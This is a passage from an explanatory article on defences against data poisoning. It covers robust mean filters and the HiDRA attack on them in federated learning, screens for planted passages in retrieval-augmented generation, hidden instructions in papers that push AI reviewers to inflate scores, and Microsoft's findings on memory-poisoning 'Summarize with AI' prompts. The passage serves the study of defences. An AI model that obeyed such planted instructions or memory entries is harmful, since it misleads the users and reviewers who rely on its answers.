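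Like the simple Mahalanobis screen, the filter computes its covariance from contaminated data. Planted inputs escaped that screen by inflating the variance, but the filter compares the variance with a value fixed in advance, so the inflation reveals them.

Step 4 will usually remove some honest inputs too. The proof requires that at least two thirds of the removed inputs are corrupted. There are only εn corrupted inputs, so the filter then removes at most εn/2 honest ones. Trying to avoid this loss is counterproductive. Diakonikolas and Kane mention an older method that removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

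An analyst who doesn't know how quickly the honest distribution tails off has no obvious way to set the threshold in step 4. One solution is to remove each input at random, with a probability that rises with its squared distance along the direction and reaches 1 for the farthest input. On average, this removes more corrupted inputs than honest ones, and in practice it usually finishes in a few rounds.

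### Why a small variance certifies the mean

The filter stops without knowing whether any planted inputs remain. What justifies this is a simple relationship between the mean and the variance.

If a corrupted share ε of the inputs moves the mean by δ in some direction, those inputs must lie on average δ/ε from the honest mean in that direction. They add roughly ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if the variance in every direction exceeds the honest variance by at most λ, the corrupted inputs can't have moved the mean by more than about √(ελ).

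The exact version splits the covariance of all the data into three parts:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_honest + εΣ_corrupted + ε(1 − ε)gg^T,

where g is the gap between the honest mean and the corrupted mean. The middle part can't be negative in any direction, so the limit on the total variance also limits g. The shift in the overall mean is ε times the length of g. The table gives the largest possible shift when the honest inputs have variance 1.

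| Largest variance allowed | Largest shift, ε = 0.05 | Largest shift, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.43 |

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of features or on what the corrupted inputs look like, so an adversary who knows the filter can do no better than the figures in the table. The one complication is that the adversary may have removed honest inputs. Removing the 5% of honest inputs farthest from the centre along one direction, on both sides, lowers the honest variance in that direction from 1 to 0.76, which leaves slightly more room for planted inputs.

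This complication produces the logarithm in the final bound. For normal data, removing a share ε of the honest inputs can lower the variance by an amount of order ε log(1/ε), so the limit in step 3 needs about that much slack. Substituting λ = ε log(1/ε) into √(ελ) gives ε√log(1/ε), and the filter estimates the mean of normal data with known covariance to within a constant multiple of this value. For ε = 0.05 the value is 0.087, compared with the plain average's shift of 5.

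This bound is probably hard to improve in the strong contamination model. Diakonikolas and Kane report that doing so would take an impractical amount of time for any method that uses only averages computed over the data, which is a broad class. If the adversary can add points but not remove them, a more elaborate filter achieves an error proportional to ε.

The bound also requires on the order of d/ε² inputs, which is 4 million in the example. It needs this many because the honest sample has to resemble its distribution in every direction at once, even after losing a share ε of its members.

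### The experiments of 2017

The first version of the filter proved that the problem could be solved, but nobody had shown that it was useful. A 2017 follow-up, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, current version 2018), reduced the amount of data required and tested the method. The team found that a naive implementation often removed no outliers because the thresholds in the proof were so cautious. They tuned the threshold until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the expected share of bad inputs, which assumes that somebody knows this share.

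In the main test, 10% of the inputs were corrupted and the data had between 100 and 400 dimensions. The team compared each estimate with the average of the honest inputs alone, which is roughly the best achievable estimate. The filter's error was almost identical to that of this benchmark at every dimension. The errors of the plain average, a simple distance screen and two other standard methods all grew with the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method came much closer to the benchmark but was still worse than the filter. The researchers drew the corrupted inputs from several fixed distributions of their choosing, so these tests provide little evidence of how the tuned filter would perform against an adversary who adapts to it.

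The other test used real data. In 2008 geneticists showed that plotting 1,387 Europeans along the two directions of greatest variation in their DNA produces something that looks like a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of these data and added artificial points, which made the map unrecognisable. A simple distance screen didn't restore it, but a version of the filter designed to estimate covariance restored most of it.

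It also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and the team thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. That is probably right if the aim is to describe most of the data, but these were correctly measured inputs from a small group, which the minimum covariance determinant also tends to exclude.

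### How much honest inputs vary

The filter's stopping rule depends on the variance of honest data, which in practice nobody supplies. If the value used is too low, the filter keeps removing honest inputs. If it is too high, the filter can stop while planted inputs remain, as the table shows. In federated learning, the right value can also change during training, and measuring it in advance would require training on clean data first.

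If the analyst knows only that the honest inputs have variance at most σ² in every direction, the best possible error is of order σ√ε, which is 0.22σ at 5% contamination. This is because a fraction ε of the honest inputs could lie σ/√ε from the rest without exceeding the variance limit. Such a group shifts the mean by about σ√ε, and an adversary can delete a real group or add a fake one. A version of the filter with a randomly chosen threshold achieves this error up to a constant factor.

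An algorithm can apparently have a guarantee without taking σ, or even an upper bound on it, as input. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) relies on an existing polynomial-time algorithm that uses no information about the honest covariance, although the faster version it cites does need an upper bound. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) write in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that any method with a guarantee must at least assume a known upper bound, which seems too strong.

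An analyst who doesn't know σ can consider every way of removing a share ε of the data and choose the one that makes the largest variance in any direction as small as possible. Removing exactly the corrupted inputs is one of the options, so the best option leaves a largest variance no greater than that of the remaining honest inputs. This method resembles the minimum covariance determinant, with the largest variance in place of the determinant. It requires knowing ε instead of σ. The error is still proportional to σ, so an analyst who doesn't know σ can't tell how accurate the estimate is.

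*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) proves that several simple procedures solve this problem well enough. Each procedure starts with equal weights on all inputs, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance and takes weight from inputs that are extreme along it. A cap on the weight of any one input keeps the total amount removed within the chosen share. The proofs apply when that share is below one third, and the paper's numerical experiments showed the same threshold. Most of the procedures require no information about how heavy-tailed the honest data are.

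They don't overcome the σ√ε barrier, however. Oliveira and colleagues obtain a smaller error for well-behaved data if the honest covariance is known, or if the honest data vary equally in every direction. For a general unknown covariance, the error again includes a term of order σ√ε, and there is theoretical evidence that no fast method can avoid it.

Higher contamination is even harder to handle. Chen and colleagues achieve an error of the best possible order, σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), for contaminated fractions ε up to one half. But their method solves a large system of polynomial constraints, and Choudhary and colleagues found that current software could not run a method of this type in reasonable time with more than ten features.

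### Splitting the data into chunks

The simplest way to find the direction of greatest variance is to build the covariance matrix, which has about 100 billion entries for a neural network with 320,000 parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top eigenvector takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. The time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so it would take about eight weeks for 320,000, and the filter may have to do this many times in each round of training.

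Memory is also a problem, since earlier filters needed at least d². *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter that reads each input once and needs memory roughly proportional to d. However, it needs more data. If only a bound on the variance is assumed, it requires on the order of d²/ε inputs instead of d/ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 2 billion inputs instead of 200,000.

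To keep the computation manageable, practical implementations cut each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters, filtered each chunk separately, and joined the results. The guarantee then applies to each chunk but not to the whole update. If an adversary can move the mean of every chunk by the same amount, the total shift is that amount times the square root of the number of chunks. The error again grows with √d, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

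Choudhary and colleagues' HiDRA attack exploits both this weakness and the slack in the stopping rule. To avoid removing honest updates, the implementations allowed a variance of about 4.5 times the estimated honest variance, and the attack keeps the variance in every chunk just under this limit. With 20% of updates planted, the table gives a largest shift of 0.96 standard deviations per chunk. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, so the combined shift is about 18 times as large.

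The team tested the attack in simulated federated learning with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on three standard image datasets with ten categories each. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, which is no better than guessing. It fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and by 62 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The filter removed none of the planted updates. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5 points against the same defence.

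HiDRA also reduces accuracy when the attacker knows less or controls a smaller share of clients than in these tests. When the attacker could see only the malicious clients' own data, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points on the three datasets. With full knowledge but only 5% of clients malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by more than 70 points.

The paper argues that the computing bottleneck is fundamental. It constructs datasets on which any aggregator with a dimension-free guarantee could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance, with little extra work. A fast aggregator would therefore provide a fast way to find that direction, and the team knew of no fast method for such data.

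This argument is weaker when there are few inputs. The paper mentions approximate methods that take time of order n²d for n inputs with d features each. With 100 clients and 320,000 parameters, that is about 3 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. When there are far fewer inputs than features, the filter can also find the direction exactly from a table of products between pairs of inputs, which is only 100 by 100 here, without building the large matrix. HiDRA therefore shows that chunking is unsafe, but the filter could have run without chunks on these examples. Without chunks, the attack could still exploit the slack in the stopping rule, but the resulting error would no longer grow with the number of parameters.

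### A faster aggregator

Two of the attack's three authors then helped to design a defence. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, present RandEigen, a version of the filter that needs neither chunks nor a figure for the honest variance. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' term for participants who may send anything at all.)

To save time, RandEigen first multiplies every update by a random matrix, which shortens the updates while roughly preserving the distances between them. With the paper's settings, an update with 262,144 parameters shrinks to about 1,250 numbers. RandEigen then finds the direction in which the shortened updates vary most, decides which updates to remove, and averages the full-length versions of the rest. The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the data.

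RandEigen stops when the largest variance hardly changes from one round to the next, instead of using a limit on the variance. This is based on the reasoning that removing planted updates changes the largest variance a lot and removing honest ones changes it little. As a backup, the algorithm also stops after 2εn rounds, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain. Both backup rules need a value for ε, and the second has no effect at ε = 0.2, the setting for the main experiments, because 1 − 5ε is zero.

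The results against HiDRA are striking. With 20% of clients malicious, the trained models had these accuracies:

| Task | RandEigen | Filter in chunks | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

The sentiment test used BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, and only 20 clients. RandEigen combined one round of MNIST updates in about 2 seconds, compared with 37 for the filter in chunks. Without chunks, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the ordinary filter at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000. With no attack, it reduced accuracy by less than 2 points. It did about as well as the older defences against several attacks that they already stopped, and it remained effective until about a third of clients were malicious.

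However, HiDRA targets a fixed variance limit, which RandEigen doesn't have. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is overfitted to that limit. Their experiments show that RandEigen stops an adversary adapted to a different defence, but they don't include an attack designed against RandEigen's own stopping rule.

A guarantee for that case would have to come from the theory, which is less reassuring than the experiments. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen in its own system, calls the stopping rule a heuristic. Lee and colleagues do prove an error bound for the rule, which holds when the contaminated fraction ε is at most 1/12 and the honest data meet a stability condition. The bound is √20 × (2/ε + 2) honest standard deviations, which is 188 at 5% contamination and 903 at 1%. It gets worse as the share of planted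 inputs falls, whereas the original filter's bound shrinks towards zero.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is useful for very large models. The error of the weaker aggregators can grow like √(εd), ignoring constants. For BERT at 5% contamination that is about 2,600, so the bound of 188 is a clear improvement. For the image network with 262,144 parameters it is about 114, so the theorem offers no obvious advantage. The bound also holds only on average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single round of training could do worse.

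Earlier aggregators had, in theory, both a near-linear running time and a dimension-free error bound, although Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) restates a result by Jules Depersin and Guillaume Lecué that achieves both without a variance bound. But its proof requires at least 300 groups of inputs for each corrupted input, so it covers contamination of at most 1 in 300, and its error bound is about 485,000√ε standard deviations. Constants in proofs are often pessimistic, but these are too large for the theorem to provide a useful guarantee in practice. Choudhary and colleagues mention another early method whose running time is proportional to nd/ε⁶. At 5% contamination, the 1/ε⁶ factor is 64 million. RandEigen may well be the first such method that anyone has run on a neural network.

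All of these guarantees concern the mean, and even a small error in the mean can be harmful. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker might succeed with updates that barely move the average in any one round of training. Even a filter that worked perfectly would let such updates through, because they satisfy the condition it checks.

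## Screening text before a language model reads it

Filters for numerical data work because people can estimate roughly how much honest inputs should vary, but nobody has a comparable estimate for text. A system that answers a question from web pages may have only five or ten passages to compare, each represented by hundreds of numbers, and honest passages differ for many reasons. Researchers have nevertheless built many screens for this setting. Most follow the detect-and-remove view, dropping suspicious passages after retrieval and letting the model answer from the rest.

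A screen should look for different things depending on whether the planted text makes a false or slanted claim, like Germain's page about hot dogs, or gives the model an instruction, such as to award a paper a high score. A false claim can read just like an honest passage, and the screen usually can't check whether it is true. An instruction to a language model is unusual in a scientific paper, so it should be easier to spot, but its author can hide it from human readers while leaving it in the file.

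### Perplexity

One approach is to look for text that no person would write. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity screen drops any passage whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If an attacker replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 20.

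This can catch attacks that insert unlikely strings of words to make a search system rank a page higher. But perplexity is an average, so a long passage dilutes the effect of a few unlikely words. In a 100-word passage that is otherwise as predictable as those four words, the same swap raises perplexity only from 2.8 to 3.1.

The bigger problem is that an attacker can use a language model to write a false passage that is as fluent as most honest text. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the perplexity of clean and planted passages and found considerable overlap. Some planted passages had unusually high values, but many fell within the normal range for clean text. Avital Shafran and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the two distributions differ markedly. Both findings could be right, since different attacks produce different kinds of text. In that case, a perplexity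 threshold protects against only some attacks.

### Why close agreement is suspicious

Another option is to embed the passages and remove those that lie far from the others, as in ordinary outlier detection. Against the most studied attack, this removes legitimate passages and keeps the malicious ones.

PoisonedRAG is an attack that plants several passages aimed at one question, all supporting the same wrong answer. The passages can't vary much, because each has to support that answer and be relevant enough for the system to retrieve it. The attack also uses a single language model to write all the passages for a question, which makes them even more alike. Ordinary pages about the same question have different authors and purposes, and many mention the answer only in passing or not at all.

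Suppose a system retrieves ten passages, five of them planted. The planted passages are 0.4 apart in the embedding space, and all other pairs are 0.88 apart, about the average for honest passages in one set of tests. The planted passages are 0.41 from the centre of the ten, and the honest ones are 0.64 from it. A screen that removed the passages farthest from the centre would remove the honest ones first. Nearest-neighbour scores failed against the tight cluster in Szalai and Horváth's artificial data for the same reason.

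Screens for retrieved text tend to treat a dense group of similar passages as the warning sign. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked whether planted passages group together in this way, using 900 cases that covered three attacks and three sets of questions. In 896 cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the honest ones. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the planted passages in a single group.

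These counts show that planted passages cluster together, but a screen that removes dense groups also relies on honest passages not clustering, which the counts don't show. Honest sources that agree closely can look just like a coordinated attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results, their screen removed 35.6% of the honest material, compared with 11.4% without the paraphrases, and the accuracy of the answers fell from 90% to 72%.

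### Four filters for dense groups

Four recent defences use density, but they differ mainly in how they decide which group of passages to remove and how they try to keep legitimate passages.

TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and treats the tighter group as suspect. Before removing that group, it checks how much wording the passages share, because planted passages tend to share more wording with each other than with genuine ones. It measures this overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common. If the overlap is low, the group may contain a single planted passage among genuine ones, so TrustRAG keeps the group and leaves the decision to a language model at a later stage.

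*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which first estimates how many passages are planted. For simple questions, it splits the passages into two clusters and finds the five most characteristic words in the whole set. If more than half the passages contain most of these words, it assumes the larger cluster is the planted one. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller cluster is. For questions that require facts from several documents, it instead counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.

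RAGDefender then ranks all pairs of passages by similarity. If it estimates that four passages were planted, it takes the six most similar pairs, because four passages form six pairs. Each passage scores points for every pair it appears in, and RAGDefender removes the four with the highest scores. The procedure needs no calls to a language model and took about 0.8 seconds per question. However, for simple questions the estimate is always at least one, because the smaller of two clusters can't be empty, so RAGDefender removes at least one passage even when none were planted.

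GuardRAG can leave the results alone. It works as follows when a system would normally use five passages.

1. Retrieve ten passages, and drop near-duplicates (those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98).
2. Find each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and find the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of the gap becomes the threshold for grouping passages. If it exceeds 0.702, a limit based on honest search results, don't group anything.
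3. Score each group of three or more passages, and remove the group with the highest score. If there is no such group, keep everything.

The score is

relevance × ln(size + 1) / spread,

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, and spread is the average distance of the group's members from that centre. Five passages with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3 score 4.8. Three with a relevance of 0.7 and a spread of 0.5 score 1.9. Relevance counts against a group here, which is odd for a search system, but makes sense if attackers write for one question and honest authors don't.

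Retrieving extra passages helps keep answers accurate after filtering. In a test with three planted passages, filtering the usual five results cut the attack success rate from 76% to 8%, but only 60% of answers were correct because little genuine evidence remained. Starting from ten results raised accuracy to 86%. The filter can't remove just one or two planted passages, because it only removes groups that reach a minimum size.

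*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes a document only if two filters both flag it, to reduce the loss of honest documents. The first filter flags documents that cluster too tightly. The second uses a language model to list the people and things in a document, its purpose, and how it relates them to each other, then compares this outline with outlines of ten documents that somebody has verified by hand. If each filter wrongly flagged 10% of honest documents and caught 90% of planted ones, and their errors were independent, the combination would wrongly remove only 1% of honest documents but catch only 81% of planted ones. SeCon-RAG relies on a later check by a language model to deal with the planted documents that remain.

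All four do very well against the attack they were designed for. The table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google.

| Defence | Model answering | Share of passages planted | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| SeCon-RAG | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 88% | 2% |
| RAGDefender | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80% | 89% | 2% |
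| GuardRAG | Llama 2 13B | 50% | 80% | 2% |

Four quite different designs all reached 2%, which suggests that this attack is easy to catch once a screen looks for clusters. Other conditions were harder. GuardRAG averaged 8% over six models on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. RAGDefender's results also depended on the system around it. In a system called BlendedRAG, with six planted passages for every honest one, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 90% to 62%.

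These tests mostly use planted passages whose authors did not try to spread them out, so they do not establish whether density is still useful against an author who knows about the clustering.

### A language model as judge

Clustering is a weak defence against a single planted passage. When one passage in five was planted, TrustRAG's clustering stage alone reduced the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 73% with no defence to 50%. Adding its second stage reduced the rate to 9%.

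In that stage, the language model writes out relevant information from its training before it receives any documents. It then compares this text with the retrieved passages, groups the claims that agree, and discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant. Finally, it chooses whether to base its answer on the text it wrote or on the documents. The stage takes three calls to the model instead of one and roughly doubles the running time.

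SeCon-RAG uses a similar check, in which the model judges whether each document fits the question, the other documents, and its own knowledge. This check seems to contribute more to the defence than the clustering does. In tests by Si and colleagues with all passages planted, removing the two filters raised the attack success rate from 8% to 25%, while removing the model's check raised it to 56%.

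This kind of judge is useful only if it knows something about the subject, and models can already answer many of the benchmark questions. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o answered between 64% and 80% of the questions correctly without any documents. When every retrieved passage is planted, a screen has no genuine evidence to recover, so TrustRAG's 83% accuracy in that case presumably comes largely from the model's memory.

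People often use retrieval because the model doesn't contain the answer. A model has no information about the hot-dog-eating abilities of technology journalists to compare with Germain's page. On recent news, a true report that a company has replaced its chief executive contradicts an older model's training data just as a planted report would. Agreement with the model is therefore better evidence on long-established facts than on obscure or recent ones.

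The judge also has to read the planted text to assess it, so an instruction hidden in a document can reach the judge too. TrustRAG held up well when its developers tested this, with prompt injections succeeding between 1% and 9% of the time.

### Signals inside the reading model

A screen can also monitor how the model responds to documents, without asking it to judge them. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) tested three such signals on Llama 3.1 8B. The first is the activations in the model's last layer, the numbers from which it computes its next word. The second is the embedding of the text it writes. The third is an uncertainty score, based on the probabilities of the words it chooses, that should rise if the documents contradict each other.

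For each of 100 questions, Levi had the model respond to up to ten different sets of five honest documents and recorded the three signals as a reference. He then replaced the honest documents with planted ones, one at a time, until most were planted. He used Grubbs' test, a standard check for a single outlier, to determine whether each new response was unusual. With ten reference values and Levi's settings, the usual cut-off is about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

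At least one signal gave an alarm in 2,010 of 2,496 cases, so the method missed the other 486 (19.5%). The signals mostly overlapped, and all three caught 1,912 of the cases. Levi also found that the screen works even when the attacker's target question is unknown. Asking the model to summarise the documents exposed the same number of cases as asking the target question. A system could therefore check documents before any user asks about them.

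The study didn't measure false positives, so the detection rate is hard to interpret. There is reason to expect a fair number from the activation and embedding tests, which compare a new response's distance from the centre with the distances of the ten reference responses. Those ten responses determine the centre, so they lie closer to it than a new honest response would. If responses varied independently in many directions, a new honest response would be about 11% farther from the centre, on average, than the reference responses. The uncertainty score doesn't have this problem, and it detected all 2,010 cases on its own.

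### Screening the training data

Bad text can also enter earlier, in the examples that teach a model to summarise. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) study attacks that insert altered summaries into a training set, for instance with the sentiment reversed or the facts changed. Their screen estimates each example's influence, which is how much the model's errors on a set of trusted documents would change if that example were given extra weight in training. It then checks the most influential examples for mismatched sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and demographic bias.

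Between 85% and 92% of the examples that the screen flagged were planted. The rest were honest, and an honest example can also have a lot of influence if it is the only one of its kind. Like the filters for high-dimensional data, this method focuses on inputs that could do damage, so an example with little influence can pass however strange it looks.

### Text that people can't see

An author can put instructions in a PDF in white letters on a white background, in a tiny font, or outside the visible page. A human reader won't see them, but text-extraction software usually passes them to the language model.

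*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) detects hidden instructions by comparing the text stored in a file with the visible text, which it extracts from an image of the page using optical character recognition (OCR). If the file contains words that the image doesn't, somebody may have hidden them, so a second program checks whether they look like instructions to a model. Murray tested the method on more than 3,000 documents, including every paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and it produced very few false positives.

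In *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used a similar text comparison and a search for instruction-like phrases to classify ten clean papers and ten with hidden instructions. They classified all twenty correctly, but twenty papers are too few to estimate an error rate. Gharami and colleagues also propose paraphrasing or shuffling the input slightly and checking whether the model's response changes a lot, on the theory that a planted instruction makes the response less stable.

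This kind of screen has an advantage over screens for false claims because it only has to check whether the text in the file matches the visible page, not judge whether a passage is true or typical. Honest authors rarely have a reason to hide a command from their readers, but editors sometimes do. Gharami and colleagues suggest that journals hide a harmless phrase in each manuscript that a language model is likely to repeat, to catch reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews. A screen at the reviewer's end could flag this phrase too, because it is also hidden.

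OCR can also replace the screening step. If the model receives only the text that OCR reads from the page, hidden words don't reach it. The remaining danger is a visible instruction in the middle of a long document that nobody reads closely.

### Instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific peer review is the best-studied case, because authors have an obvious motive to manipulate reviews and some conferences now use language models to assist reviewers. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) added sentences to 100 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), telling the reviewer to ignore weaknesses and raise the score. The average rating from five models rose from 5.72 to 7.33 out of 10. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's average rose from 4.23 to 8.49, while that of DeepReviewer, a model built for reviewing papers,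 rose only from 5.38 to 5.69.

The researchers then trained a small language model to write more effective instructions, using DeepReviewer's scores as feedback. They tested these instructions on newer models that weren't used in the training, and compared the models' decisions on 300 papers with the conference's.

| AI reviewer | Average rating, clean | Average rating, planted text | Rejected papers it would accept, clean | Rejected papers it would accept, planted text |
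|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.54 | 24.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5.24 | 7.41 | 19.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.56 | 6.17 | 32.7% | 51.6% |

Stronger models released since then may resist better, as GPT-5.4 did here. But even on clean papers, all three models agreed only loosely with human reviewers, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

In this study, an undefended DeepReviewer accepted 30.1% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and 48.3% when they contained planted text. Warning the model about planted instructions reduced the 48.3% to 43.6%. SafeReview trains the reviewer instead of screening the paper. Over several rounds, an attacking model learns to raise the reviewer's scores, and the reviewer learns to give the review it would have given the clean paper. This training reduced the figure to 38.2%, a little over half of the way back to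 30.1%, and made the reviewer slightly more accurate on clean papers.

Xin and colleagues also tried PromptGuard 2, a small program that detects injected instructions. It can read only about 500 tokens at a time, so they divided each paper into sections and rejected the paper if the program flagged any section. Only 10.6% of bad papers got through, but the method also rejected 88.1% of the good ones. The researchers call this over-blocking, and it may be, but the good papers in this comparison contained planted text too, so a detector that worked well would also have rejected most of them. The rejection rate on papers without planted text would show whether the program over-blocks.

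The same study found that unusually close agreement between scores can be a sign of manipulation, as it can between retrieved passages. DeepReviewer rates each paper four times, and on clean papers the ratings usually differ a little, with a standard deviation of 0.88. In 140 cases where the attack had worked and the defence later reversed it, the standard deviation under attack was 0.09. Typically all four ratings were 6, just high enough for acceptance. However, these cases were hand-picked, and honest reviewers sometimes agree too.

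### Microsoft's report on recommendation poisoning

Some companies already use hidden instructions to promote themselves. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction in its memory, it can influence answers weeks later.

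Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available. These companies are strategic sources, and many of their pages probably contain useful information.

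The report counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Among other protections, Microsoft filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and provides a page where users can view and delete what the assistant remembers. It also advises companies to search their email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search would find the prompts in the report but could miss prompts that are worded differently.

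The method also bypasses most screens for retrieved documents. The instruction arrives as part of the user's own request, so a system that trusts users but not web pages may trust it. By the time the user asks for a recommendation, the instruction is already in the assistant's memory, so even a perfect screen of the pages it then retrieves would not detect it.

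## Limiting the influence of every input instead of detecting bad ones

The filters and text screens described so far are meant to identify bad inputs. On the second view, a system often doesn't need to judge individual inputs or contributors. If no small group of inputs can move the result far, whatever they contain, a planted input can stay in the pool without doing much harm.

Plain averaging fails this test, as the clinic's waiting times showed. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted sum of the inputs tolerates even one participant who can send anything. If an input has weight w, its sender can move the result by any amount D by adding D/w to that input.

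Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, give a current definition of what an aggregator should do instead. Suppose up to f of n inputs are bad. The aggregator F is robust if, for every subset S of n − f inputs,

‖F − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ × (largest variance of S in any direction).

The honest inputs are one of these subsets, so the result must lie near their mean, even though the aggregator cannot identify which subset they are. The constant κ can't be smaller than f/(n − 2f). With two bad inputs in ten, this minimum is one third, so the best possible guarantee still allows an error of about 0.58 honest standard deviations. The minimum grows without limit as f approaches half of n.

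### Four aggregators for shared training

In federated learning, the inputs are the clients' updates, x₁ to xₙ. Four aggregators appear in nearly every comparison.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. For parameter j it returns

median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ).

With single numbers, the median has the further attraction that a source usually gains nothing by exaggerating.

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It sorts the n values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest:

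(x₍f+1₎ⱼ + … + x₍n−f₎ⱼ) / (n − 2f),

where x₍ᵢ₎ⱼ is the i-th smallest value of parameter j.

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and returns the v that minimises the total distance to all of them:

Σ ‖xᵢ − v‖.

Squaring the distances would give the ordinary mean.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the submitted updates. It gives each update the score

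sᵢ = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to xᵢ,

and picks the lowest. As *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out, it assumes that n is at least 2f + 3.

Suppose seven clients train a model with two parameters. Five are honest and send the updates (2, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), whose mean is (2, 2). The other two send identical planted updates. The table shows the result when the planted updates are far from the honest ones and when they are close.

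| Aggregator | Planted at (12, −8) | Planted at (2.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4.86, −0.86) | (2.14, 1.86) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 1.67) | (2.17, 1.83) |
| Geometric median | (2.31, 1.69) | (2.31, 1.69) |
| Krum | (2, 2) | (2.5, 1.5) |

Against the distant pair, the mean is off by 4.0 and the other methods by at most 0.5. Against the nearby pair, the mean is off by only 0.2, and Krum does worst because it selects a planted update. The two planted updates are identical, so each has a neighbour at distance zero, which lowers its score. The geometric median gives the same answer in both cases because an input's influence on it depends only on the input's direction.

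The median looks perfect here only because three of the five honest clients share the middle value of each parameter. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-parameter example in which the median fails. The honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the planted values are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

### Measuring and capping influence

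Statisticians have a tool for measuring how far one input can move an estimate, called the sensitivity curve. For an added input z, it is

n × (result with z − result without z).

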